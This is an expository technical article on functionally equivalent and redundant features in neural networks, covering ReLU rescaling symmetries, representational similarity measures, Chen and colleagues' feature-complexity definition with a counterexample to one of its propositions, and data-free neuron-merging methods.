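# Functionally equivalent features and feature redundancy in neural networks

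## Features, representations and ways of being the same

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples, but does not require each unit to compute something different. Trained networks often contain exact copies of units, rescaled copies, and groups of units that carry the same information in different forms. Features are quantities that the network computes internally. Two features are functionally equivalent if one can replace the other, after a stated transformation, without changing what the network computes. A feature is redundant if other features already supply what it contributes.

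People ask whether features are the same for several practical reasons. One is to count what a network has learned. If 200 of a layer's 512 units duplicate others, 512 overstates how many things the layer computes. Another is to compress the network. Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, report that they could merge many features of trained networks with little effect on performance, and without the retraining that pruning methods often need. Many of the tools for measuring similarity come from comparisons between networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, asked whether networks with different random starting weights learn similar things, whether layers in different architectures correspond, and how much the training data matters. Neuroscientists use related methods to compare brain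 areas, species, and brains with artificial networks.

### Layers, neurons and weights

In the simplest kind of network each layer is a list of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by an incoming weight, adds up the results together with a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Its outgoing weights set how much that activation contributes to each neuron of the next layer, or to each output. With a single layer between input and output, the whole computation is a sum over neurons:

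$$f(x) = \sum_j u_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + c_j)$$

Here $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$, $c_j$ is its bias, $u_j$ holds its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function.

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. For example, multiplying an input of 3 by 10 changes the output from 3 to 30, while multiplying an input of −3 by 10 leaves the output at 0. The rule fails for negative multipliers. Multiplying an input of 3 by −1 changes the output from 3 to 0, not to −3.

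A very small network with a pair of bits, $(a, b)$, as input shows what follows from this. Neuron 1 reads $a$, with incoming weights (1, 0), and neuron 2 reads $b$, with incoming weights (0, 1). Both are ReLU neurons with zero bias. A linear readout, which is a weighted sum with no ReLU after it, takes neuron 1 with weight 1 for the first output and neuron 2 with weight 1 for the second, so the outputs are $a$ and $b$.

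If we multiply neuron 1's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation when $a = 1$ rises from 1 to 10. The readout multiplies that 10 by 0.1, so the output does not change.

| Input (a, b) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, rescaled | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 10 | (1, 0) |
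| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 10 | (1, 1) |

The trick does not depend on the input being bits. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give the general proof in one line. For any positive $\alpha$,

$$\alpha^{-1}u_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha w_j \cdot x + \alpha c_j) = u_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + c_j)$$

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Since $\alpha$ can be any positive number, every ReLU network belongs to a continuous family of networks with different weights and identical outputs.

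### What the word "feature" refers to

Whether two features are the same depends on what counts as one feature, and usage varies considerably. Chen and colleagues use the word both for a layer's whole feature map, meaning all its activations in response to one input, and for a property of the training data that the network has learned. In their notation, the feature map of a layer with $d$ neurons contains $d$ single features, one per neuron.

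Convolutional networks process images by sliding small filters across them. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* notes that some researchers call the whole grid a channel and each position in it a neuron, while others call the filter itself a neuron.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what networks compute internally, often use "feature" in another sense. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, identifies features with directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is then a special case. In the two-bit network, the sum $a + b$ is such a feature. Neither neuron computes it, but adding their activations gives its value. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) separates how a layer encodes a feature from how much of the feature is present in an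 input. A vector with one entry per neuron gives the direction and strength of the encoding, and a single number for each input gives the extent to which the feature is present.

The main reason to study directions instead of neurons is that many neurons are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on its activation changes the behaviour tied to each. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" is now mainly used in a narrower sense, for a direction in a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second model, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out a problem with these dictionaries,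 which is that they do not decompose the activations uniquely.

Below, "feature" without further qualification means the activation of one neuron or channel.

### The activation matrix and the RSM

Comparing features requires their values on a common set of inputs. These values are usually stored in an activation matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, so each column holds one feature's values across all inputs. The literature calls this matrix the layer's representation. For the two-bit network, it consists of the columns "Neuron 1" and "Neuron 2" in the table above. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) use this layout in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, as do Kornblith and colleagues. Theiss and colleagues put neurons in the rows, which changes only how the formulas look.

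Many comparisons do not use the activation matrix directly. They first compute a representational similarity matrix (RSM), a table with an entry for every pair of inputs. In the version that matters here, the entry is the inner product of the layer's two responses: multiply them neuron by neuron and add up. The original two-bit network has this RSM:

| | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
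| **(0, 0)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **(0, 1)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **(1, 0)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **(1, 1)** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The size of an RSM does not depend on the number of neurons, so researchers can compare layers of different widths without matching individual neurons. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score, compares two RSMs.

The RSM is also a sum with one term per neuron. If $v_j$ is the column of activations of neuron $j$, then

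$$\mathrm{RSM} = \sum_j v_j v_j^{\top}$$

so a neuron contributes in proportion to the square of its scale. Neuron 1 contributes 1 to every entry where both inputs have $a = 1$. After the rescaling by 10 it contributes 100. In the original network the input (1, 1) has the same inner product, 1, with (0, 1) and with (1, 0). In the rescaled network those two numbers are 1 and 100, although the outputs have not moved.

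### Which transformations count

Two representations can differ in every number and still be the same for some purpose. Klabunde and colleagues make this precise by choosing a group of transformations and calling two representations equivalent if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. Which representations count as equivalent therefore depends largely on the choice of group.

| Transformation | Effect on the activation matrix | Effect on the RSM | Can a ReLU layer absorb it in its own weights? |
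|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders the columns | None | Yes |
| Positive rescaling of single neurons | Multiplies each column by its own positive number | Usually changes it | Yes |
| Overall positive scaling | Multiplies every entry by one number | Multiplies every entry by that number squared | Yes |
| Rotation (including reflection) | Mixes the columns, keeps distances and angles between rows | None | Only if it is a permutation |
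| Any invertible linear map | Mixes and stretches the columns | Usually changes it | Only if it combines a permutation with positive rescaling |

The argument for the most permissive choice, ignoring any invertible linear map, is that the next layer can compensate for the map. If that layer multiplies the activations $X$ by weights $W$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product unchanged. Raghu and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 that a similarity score should ignore all such maps. Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the conclusion. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the test set, a score that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same result for all representations of full rank, however different they are. Such a score also discards the relative size of directions, which seems to be meaningful because networks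 trained from different random starts have similar large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues recommend ignoring only rotation and overall scaling.

That deliberately leaves out the rescaling of single neurons. Any invertible linear map can be broken down into a rotation, a stretching along separate axes, and another rotation. A score unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of single neurons would therefore be unaffected by every invertible linear map, and the first problem would return. But single neurons in a ReLU network can be rescaled without changing the network's function, so a score of the recommended kind can show a difference between networks that compute the same function.

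The last column of the table covers the changes a layer can make through its own weights, before the ReLU, that the next layer can still undo. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) look for every invertible matrix $A$ for which some matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for all $z$. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, only permutations do. With ReLU, the matrices that qualify are permutations combined with positive rescaling of single neurons.

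The two-bit network shows why rotation fails the test. Rotating the totals by 45 degrees before the ReLU turns $(a, b)$ into $((a-b)/\sqrt{2},\,(a+b)/\sqrt{2})$. The input (0, 1) then gives (−0.71, 0.71), and the ReLU sets the negative number to zero. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) end up at (0, 0), (0, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), which are evenly spaced on a line. No linear readout can recover $a$ from them, because $a$ is 0, 0 and 1 at those points. If the rotation came after the ReLU, the readout could undo it.

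Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes) with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the weights and biases of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). A random permutation combined with random positive rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. They speculate that this is why single neurons are a sensible unit of analysis in ReLU networks. Earlier work had found single neurons easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and in their own tests that advantage disappeared in layers whose output had no ReLU. These results give some support for counting features by neuron, but only in layers with a suitable activation function.

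### Same activations, same up to a transformation, same effect

Two features can be called the same if they have equal activations on every input, if a transformation from an agreed group turns one into the other, or if they have the same effect on the output. Features can easily meet some of these criteria but not others. For example, rescaling neuron 1 changes its activations by a factor of 10, so the original and rescaled features fail the first criterion but meet the second if the group includes rescaling. They also meet the third, because the outgoing weight compensates for the change.

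The opposite case arises if we add to the two-bit network a third neuron with the same incoming weights as neuron 1 but outgoing weights of zero. Neurons 1 and 3 then have equal activations on every input. If neuron 1 is deleted, the network can no longer output $a$ correctly, while deleting neuron 3 changes nothing. The difference lies entirely in the outgoing weights, so comparing the two neurons' activations would not reveal it.

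Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry for whole networks. Two models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, but if their outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. The transformations above also can't be applied to outputs, because each output has a fixed meaning. Swapping the two hidden neurons of the two-bit network, together with their weights, doesn't change its output, but swapping its two outputs turns a correct (1, 0) into an incorrect (0, 1).

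Whether two neurons appear to be duplicates depends on which inputs one tests. Neurons 1 and 2 have identical activations on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so an experimenter with only those two inputs would take them for duplicates, but their activations differ on (1, 0). Here one can check all four inputs, but nobody can check every possible input to an image classifier. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that two models may agree on a test set merely because its inputs are easy to classify. Comparing weights can avoid the problem, because two neurons in the same layer with equal incoming weights and equal biases have equal activations on every input.

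## When two features are functionally equivalent

Some changes to a network's weights leave its output the same on every possible input. Theiss and colleagues list such changes for networks with one hidden layer, building on earlier lists by Şimşek and colleagues and by Martinelli and colleagues. Each entry is an exact form of redundancy that you can check with a little arithmetic.

### Exact cases in one hidden layer

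Consider a network that takes a single number $x$ and has one hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weight 1, zero bias and outgoing weight 3. It computes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so an input of 4 gives 12.

Two neurons can compute the same function. For example, both could have incoming weight 1 and zero bias, with outgoing weights of 1 and 2. At $x = 4$, both activations are 4, and the output is 4 + 8 = 12. The output depends on the outgoing weights only through their sum, so 5 and −2 would work just as well.

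The second neuron could also be a rescaled copy that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)$ and has outgoing weight 0.2. The activations at $x = 4$ are then 4 and 40, and the output is again 4 + 8 = 12. The S-shaped function tanh doesn't allow such rescaling, but it satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the output unchanged.

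Neurons can also cancel each other out. If we add two neurons that both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ to the original network, with outgoing weights 7 and −7, their contributions cancel for every input. At $x = 4$, for example, they contribute 21 and −21. Theiss and colleagues call such a set of neurons a zero group, which can also be a single neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The feature in a zero group can be anything a ReLU neuron can compute, even if it is irrelevant to the network's task. Similarly, constant neurons, whose incoming weights are zero, each add a fixed number to the output, so adding them leaves the output unchanged as long as these numbers cancel.

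Linear groups are less obvious. They rest on the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$$

Two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with outgoing weights 1 and −1, together contribute the linear function $x$. For example, they contribute 4 − 0 = 4 at $x = 4$ and 0 − 4 = −4 at $x = -4$. Adding this linear group to a network changes its output unless other groups subtract the same function. If both outgoing weights are one half instead, the pair matches a single $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ neuron up to a linear term. Their sum is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$, so other neurons must add $x/2$ to recover the original neuron's output.

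Theiss and colleagues give an example in which the lines do cancel. The tent function rises from 0 at $x = -1$ to 1 at $x = 0$, falls back to 0 at $x = 1$, and is 0 everywhere else. Three neurons are enough to compute it: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, with outgoing weights 1, −2 and 1. If we reverse the sign of every incoming weight and bias but keep the outgoing weights, the function stays the same, because the difference between the two networks is $(x+1) - 2x + (x-1) = 0$.

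| x | Activations, original network | Activations, reversed network | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 3) | 0 |
| −0.5 | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

No neuron in one network is a copy, or a rescaled copy, of a neuron in the other. Neither network has a redundant neuron, because the tent changes slope at three points and a ReLU neuron with one input can change the output's slope at only one. So even after every redundant neuron has been removed from a ReLU network, the remaining features are not necessarily the only ones that could compute the same function.

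### Three operations on features, and a test

These changes look quite different when written as changes to weights. Their effects on activations are simpler. Theiss and colleagues prove that every change on their list, apart from reordering the neurons, amounts to some sequence of three operations on features, or their reverses:

- Addition appends a new feature to the layer. Zero groups and constant neurons work this way.
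- Duplication repeats a feature that is already there.
- Scaling multiplies a feature by a nonzero number. Rescaling a ReLU neuron and flipping the sign of a tanh neuron are both cases of it.

A linear group adds two features that point in opposite directions. Each feature appears once for every neuron in the group that points in its direction. If the group matches an existing neuron, one of the two directions is already present, so only the other is new.

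The activation function determines which features must remain after these changes. With tanh, every feature of the smallest network persists, up to a nonzero factor, in every larger network reachable by them. The same holds for functions such as ELU, which have none of the relevant symmetries. With ReLU the guarantee is weaker. Each place where the output bends needs at least one neuron, but that neuron can be active on either side of the bend, as in the tent. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, allow linear groups but not rescaling, so in a GELU network $\sigma(10z)$ is a different feature from $\sigma(z)$, and no change to the outgoing weights can compensate for the difference.

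It would be tedious to decide whether two networks are related in this way by searching for a sequence of operations, and Theiss and colleagues supply a test that avoids the search. For ReLU it starts by splitting each neuron into a bent part and a straight part:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}|z| + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

The bent part depends on where the neuron's total $z$ crosses zero. Put all neurons that cross zero at the same place into one class $q$, whichever way they face. Then compute two things, leaving any constant neurons aside for the moment:

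$$\beta_q = \sum_{j \in q} \lVert (w_j, c_j) \rVert\, u_j \qquad\qquad r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j u_j\,(w_j \cdot x + c_j)$$

Here $\lVert (w_j, c_j) \rVert$ is the length of the vector of neuron $j$'s incoming weights and bias. The number $\beta_q$ (a vector if there are several outputs) measures how sharply the output bends at that place, and $r$ contains the straight parts, including the fixed contributions of constant neurons. Two ReLU networks, possibly of different widths, are related by the changes on the list if and only if they have the same $\beta_q$ for every class and the same $r$.

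The examples above pass this test. For $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the only class has $\beta = 3$. The duplicates give 1 + 2 = 3, and the rescaled pair gives 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. The zero group forms its own class, with $\beta = 0$. Both tent networks have $\beta$ values of $\sqrt{2}$, −2 and $\sqrt{2}$, and $r = 0$.

To prove one direction, Theiss and colleagues check that no change on the list alters $\beta_q$ or $r$. For the other, they build a third network by combining the second network with a copy of the first whose outgoing weights are negated. If the first two networks agree on $\beta_q$ and $r$, the third outputs zero everywhere, and its neurons fall into zero groups, linear groups and constant neurons. Adding it to the first network is therefore an allowed change. The first network then cancels against its negated copy, leaving the second.

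These results apply to networks with one hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list accounts for every pair of networks with the same function. They also note that deeper networks allow further changes across layers that preserve the function, for example when an intermediate layer collapses.

### Interchangeable layer by layer

Chen and colleagues define functional equivalence for networks of any depth. Their definition compares two networks, $a$ and $b$, with the same architecture and different weights. Take network $b$'s activations at some layer, convert them with an invertible linear map, and feed them into the next layer of network $a$. The features are functionally equivalent if the result matches what $b$ itself computes at that next layer, after a second invertible linear map, and if this works at every layer. Their equation 4 states the condition, here with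 slightly shorter symbols:

$$\tau_{l+1}\big(Z^{l+1}(\theta_b, x)\big) = f^{\,l+1}\big(\theta_a^{l+1},\, \tau_l(Z^l(\theta_b, x))\big) \quad \text{for all } x \in D \text{ and } l \in [1, L-1]$$

$Z^l(\theta_b, x)$ is $b$'s activations at layer $l$ on input $x$, and $f^{\,l+1}(\theta_a^{l+1}, \cdot)$ is layer $l+1$ with $a$'s weights. The maps $\tau_l$ and $\tau_{l+1}$ convert $b$'s activations into $a$'s, $D$ is a dataset, and $L$ is the number of layers. In the two-bit network from the previous section, let $b$ be the original and $a$ the version with neuron 1 rescaled by 10. The first map multiplies neuron 1's activation by 10, and the second changes nothing. Network $a$'s readout multiplies that activation by 0.1, which cancels the factor of 10, so both sides equal $(a, b)$, the two input bits.

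Chen and colleagues phrase the definition in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them. The vocabulary translates directly:

| Category theory | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Category | The architecture |
| Object | The shape of a layer's activations, or of the input or output (3 × 224 × 224 for a colour image) |
| Arrow | A type of layer, such as a convolution |
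| Functor | A set of weights, which turns each type of layer into a particular function |
| Natural isomorphism | One invertible map per object, such that the layers become interchangeable |

They compare the category to a class in object-oriented programming and the functor to an object of that class. A natural isomorphism requires that converting $b$'s activations and then running $a$'s layer give the same result as running $b$'s layer and then converting. Equation 4 is this condition, except at the first layer.

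Equation 4 starts from the activations of layer 1, so it never runs network $a$'s first layer. If two networks have the same later layers but entirely different first layers, identity maps satisfy the equation, because $b$'s activations pass through the same weights in either network. The two networks can still disagree about every image. The full definition of a natural isomorphism includes the first layer, but it also allows transformations of the input. It allows a linear map on the outputs too, so a classifier that swaps "cat" and "dog" would count as equivalent to one that doesn't.

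Requiring the maps at the input and the output to be the identity solves both problems. The activations of the two networks then match at layer 1 up to $\tau_1$, and applying the equation layer by layer shows that the outputs agree. The definition makes most sense with this requirement, and what follows assumes it. The equation still only requires agreement on the dataset $D$, although Chen and colleagues describe their definition as data-agnostic.

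Under this reading, the definition requires more than computing the same function. The two tent networks have the same output everywhere, but at $x = 2$ one has activations (3, 2, 1) and the other (0, 0, 0). No invertible linear map turns the first into the second, so the networks don't meet the definition. Neither do a layer and a smaller copy of it with the duplicates merged, because an invertible linear map needs the same number of dimensions on both sides.

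### Which maps pass through a ReLU

The definition allows any invertible linear map between the two networks' activations. But network $a$ has to produce the transformed activations with a ReLU, so a change $A$ to its totals $z$ must meet the condition from the previous section, for some matrix $B$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Az) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

Godfrey and colleagues showed that only permutations combined with positive rescalings satisfy this equation. If one row of $A$ mixes two totals, such as $z_1 + z_2$, the left side bends along the line $z_1 + z_2 = 0$, but the right side can bend only where $z_1$ or $z_2$ is zero. So each row of $A$ has a single nonzero entry. That entry can't be negative, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is positive only where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is zero, and neither is a multiple of the other. $A$ must therefore be a permutation with positive factors.

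One may choose such a matrix freely for every hidden layer of a plain ReLU network. Godfrey and colleagues give the weights that compensate:

$$W_l' = A_l\,W_l\,A_{l-1}^{-1}, \qquad c_l' = A_l\,c_l$$

Each layer undoes the previous layer's change and applies its own, while the network's input and output stay unchanged. Residual networks, in which a shortcut adds a layer's input to a later layer's output, have less freedom because layers joined by shortcuts must share the same matrix. Godfrey and colleagues found no way to state the rule for a layer inside a residual block.

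The argument about bends depends on allowing all possible totals, but more maps can preserve equivalence on a limited dataset. If all of a layer's totals are positive on every input in $D$, the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and it also leaves mixtures of them unchanged as long as the mixed totals are positive. For equivalence beyond the dataset, though, "any invertible linear map" includes many more maps than a ReLU network can implement through changes to its weights.

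### Linear mode connectivity

Chen and colleagues further assume that the maps are permutations, which match the neurons of one network one to one with those of the other. They base this assumption on linear mode connectivity (LMC). Two trained networks are linearly connected if every network on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as they do. For weights $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, the networks on this line have weights $\alpha\theta_a + (1-\alpha)\theta_b$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1.

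Two independently trained networks usually fail this test. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to find pairs that pass. One is to train a network briefly, for example for five epochs, and then train two copies of it separately. The other is to train two networks independently and reorder the neurons of one so that its weights or activations are as close as possible to those of the other. For the second method, Zhou and colleagues made their residual networks 32 times wider, following earlier work that had needed this width to remove the drop in performance along the line.

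According to Chen and colleagues' Proposition 2.2, if two networks are linearly connected after such a reordering, their features are functionally equivalent. Their proof starts from a stronger property, which Zhou and colleagues discovered and named layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC). It concerns the activations of the networks along the line. At every layer, the activations of the mixed network should equal the same mixture of the two original networks' activations:

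$$Z^l(\alpha\theta_a + (1-\alpha)\theta_b,\, x) = \alpha Z^l(\theta_a, x) + (1-\alpha)Z^l(\theta_b, x)$$

Starting from this property leaves a gap. Zhou and colleagues proved that LLFC implies LMC, with an error of at most $2\epsilon$ for the mixed networks if both original networks have an error of at most $\epsilon$. They have only empirical evidence that LMC implies LLFC. In image classifiers trained on three datasets, LLFC accompanied LMC in nearly all layers. They also state LLFC only up to a positive factor, which Chen and colleagues leave out.

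A more serious problem comes in the step for linear layers. Write $W_a$ and $W_b$ for the two networks' weights at a layer, and $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ for the activations that come into it. LLFC requires

$$\big(\alpha W_a + (1-\alpha)W_b\big)\big(\alpha Z_a + (1-\alpha)Z_b\big) = \alpha W_a Z_a + (1-\alpha)W_b Z_b$$

Multiplying out and simplifying gives

$$(W_a - W_b)(Z_a - Z_b) = 0$$

The algebra is correct up to here. Chen and colleagues then conclude that network $a$'s layer, given $b$'s activations, computes the same thing as $b$'s layer, or $W_a Z_b = W_b Z_b$, but this doesn't follow. The earlier equation implies only that the difference between the two layers is the same on $Z_a$ as on $Z_b$, not that it is zero. In the first layer, for example, both networks receive the same input, so $Z_a - Z_b$ is zero and the equation holds for any weights.

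A small example serves as a counterexample to the proposition. The inputs are pairs of numbers, with (1, 2) and (2, 1) in the positive class and (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) in the negative class. Network $a$ outputs the first number of the pair, network $b$ outputs the second, and the sign of the output gives the class. Although they rely on different inputs, both networks classify all four pairs correctly. So does every mixture of the two, so LMC holds. LLFC also holds exactly, because the networks are linear. On (1, 2), network $a$ outputs 1 and $b$ outputs 2, while on (2, 1), $a$ outputs 2 and $b$ outputs 1. With a single output, an invertible linear map is multiplication by a nonzero number, and multiplying by the same number can't turn both 1 into 2 and 2 into 1, so no such map turns the outputs of $a$ into those of $b$.

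The proposition would hold in this case if the map at the input were allowed to swap the two numbers, but then "equivalent" networks could respond differently to the same input.

Measurements on real networks also count against the conclusion. If the proof worked, the reordered network's activations would match the other network's at every layer. To rule out that LLFC held for this trivial reason, Zhou and colleagues measured the angle between the activations of linearly connected networks and found that they were clearly not aligned. (Zhanpeng Zhou and Junchi Yan also co-wrote Chen and colleagues' paper.) Godfrey and colleagues likewise found that permutations with rescaling match independently trained networks less well than general linear maps do, which suggests that one network's neurons are not simply the other's in a new order. LMC is therefore weak support for treating the maps as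 permutations. The restriction to permutations is better seen as a choice by Chen and colleagues, and it can be judged by what it does within one network.

### Turning the definition on a single network

To look for redundancy inside one network, Chen and colleagues compare the network with itself. Identity permutations always satisfy equation 4. They prove in Theorem 2.3 that other permutations also satisfy it if and only if some layer contains two features with equal activations.

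With the input fixed, the theorem holds because a self-map must leave the first layer's activations unchanged on every input, then the second layer's, and so on. A permutation can move one feature into another's place without changing the activations only if the two features are equal. Conversely, swapping two equal features has no effect.

Without a fixed input, the theorem fails. If the two-bit network instead has a single output, $a + b$, swapping the activations of its two neurons never changes the output, so equation 4 holds with a swap at the hidden layer and no change at the output. The neurons are still different, since one reads $a$ and the other reads $b$. Swapping their activations is also different from replacing one with the other. Replacing neuron 2's activation with neuron 1's makes the output $2a$, which is wrong whenever the bits differ.

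Chen and colleagues use the theorem to count a layer's features. They order the features by saying that one covers another if a self-map carries the second to the first. Permutations are reversible, so two features related this way are equal. The layer's feature complexity is the largest number of features that are not equivalent to one another, which here is the number of distinct features. A layer of five neurons with activations $v, v, v, w, w$ has feature complexity 2.

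How well does this number describe what the network computes? The four networks below all compute $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

| Hidden neurons, with outgoing weights in parentheses | Number of neurons | Feature complexity | Fewest neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) (1), ReLU(x) (2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) (1), ReLU(10x) (0.2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) (3), ReLU(x − 1) (7), ReLU(x − 1) (−7) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

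Feature complexity handles duplicates correctly, but it counts a rescaled copy as a new feature, and it counts features whose effects cancel. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different feature complexities, because the measure depends on their weights.

Rescaling is the easier of the two problems to fix. If we rescale every ReLU neuron so that its incoming weights and bias form a vector of length 1, and adjust the outgoing weights to match, rescaled copies become exact duplicates. Theiss and colleagues do this in the proof of their test. Klabunde and colleagues mention a related step for comparing networks, normalising the columns of the activation matrix before matching neurons. Cancelling neurons are harder to fix because we have to look at their outgoing weights to see that they are useless, and feature complexity ignores those weights.

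Another option is to allow every invertible linear map that the original definition permits, not only permutations. A self-map other than the identity then exists whenever some feature is a weighted sum of the others, and the natural count of distinct features is the number of linearly independent ones, which is the rank of the activation matrix. This count treats rescaled copies as redundant without any extra step. It also treats a neuron as redundant if it computes the sum of two others, even though it duplicates neither.

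### Equality needs a tolerance

All the definitions so far require exact equality, which is rare in trained networks. Training starts from random weights, and nothing requires two neurons to end up exactly equal. In the abstract on the conference's website, Chen and colleagues wrote that equivalent features "hardly exist". The published abstract omits the remark and reports that functional equivalence is widespread among the features of a single network. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to exact equality and the second to approximate equality, but the second then depends on how close two features must be to count as equivalent.

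Equivalence within a tolerance, unlike exact equality, is not transitive: feature 1 can be equivalent to feature 2, and feature 2 to feature 3, even though feature 1 is not equivalent to feature 3. Suppose three features differ on only one input, where their activations are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and we treat features as equivalent if they differ by at most 1. The first and third are then distinct, so the largest set in which no two features are equivalent has two members. But if we merge the first two into their average, 0.3, the result differs from the third by 0.9, so those merge too, leaving one feature. The layer's complexity is therefore 1 or 2, depending on the procedure.

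The tolerance also has to account for the scale of the weights. Dividing the incoming weights and biases of these three ReLU neurons by 10 and multiplying their outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the activations become 0, 0.06 and 0.12, and all three fall well within the tolerance. A difference in activation changes the output by that difference times the outgoing weight, so a difference of 0.01 is harmless with an outgoing weight of 1 but shifts the output by 10 with an outgoing weight of 1,000. In deeper networks, later layers can enlarge or shrink the error further. Chen and colleagues' merging algorithm sets its threshold on distances between weights, including outgoing weights.

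## Finding equivalent features by comparing weights

Duplicate neurons have equal incoming weights and biases, so one can look for them by comparing these parameters, without running the network on any data. Trained neurons rarely match exactly, so a method needs a rule for which mismatches to tolerate and a way to merge the neurons that satisfy it.

### Merging neurons without data

Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea to shrink trained networks. If neurons $i$ and $j$ are duplicates, one can delete $j$ and add its outgoing weights to those of $i$. The output stays the same for any activation function. For neurons that match only roughly, they score the damage that deleting $j$ would do:

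$$s_{ij} = \langle u_j^2 \rangle\, \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_j$ include the biases, and the angle brackets denote an average over the neurons of the next layer. The score times the average squared length of the layer's input is an upper bound on the expected squared change in the next layer's totals. The score is small if the two neurons are nearly alike, or if neuron $j$ hardly affects the next layer. The algorithm merges the pair with the lowest score, updates the scores and repeats.

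Srinivas and Babu tested this method on a layer of 500 neurons in a handwritten-digit classifier that was 99.06% accurate before pruning. They compared the method with deleting the neurons with the smallest weights and with deleting neurons at random.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy after merging | After deleting the smallest | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
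| 420 | 98.35% | 96.50% | 91.37% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

In CaffeNet, a much larger image classifier, they removed about 35% of the parameters and lost 2.2 percentage points of accuracy.

### Iterative feature merging

Chen and colleagues also merge two neurons at a time without data, in an algorithm they call iterative feature merging (IFM). Their equation 6 measures the distance between neurons $m$ and $n$ by adding the squared differences between their incoming and outgoing weights:

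$$D_{mn} = \lVert w_m - w_n \rVert^2 + \lVert u_m - u_n \rVert^2$$

In each layer, IFM works as follows:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of neurons.
2. If the smallest distance is more than $\beta$ times the largest, stop and go on to the next layer.
3. Otherwise merge the closest pair into one neuron, whose incoming weights are the sum of theirs and whose outgoing weights are the average.
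4. Return to step 1.

The number of neurons left is the estimate of the layer's feature complexity. Chen and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2.

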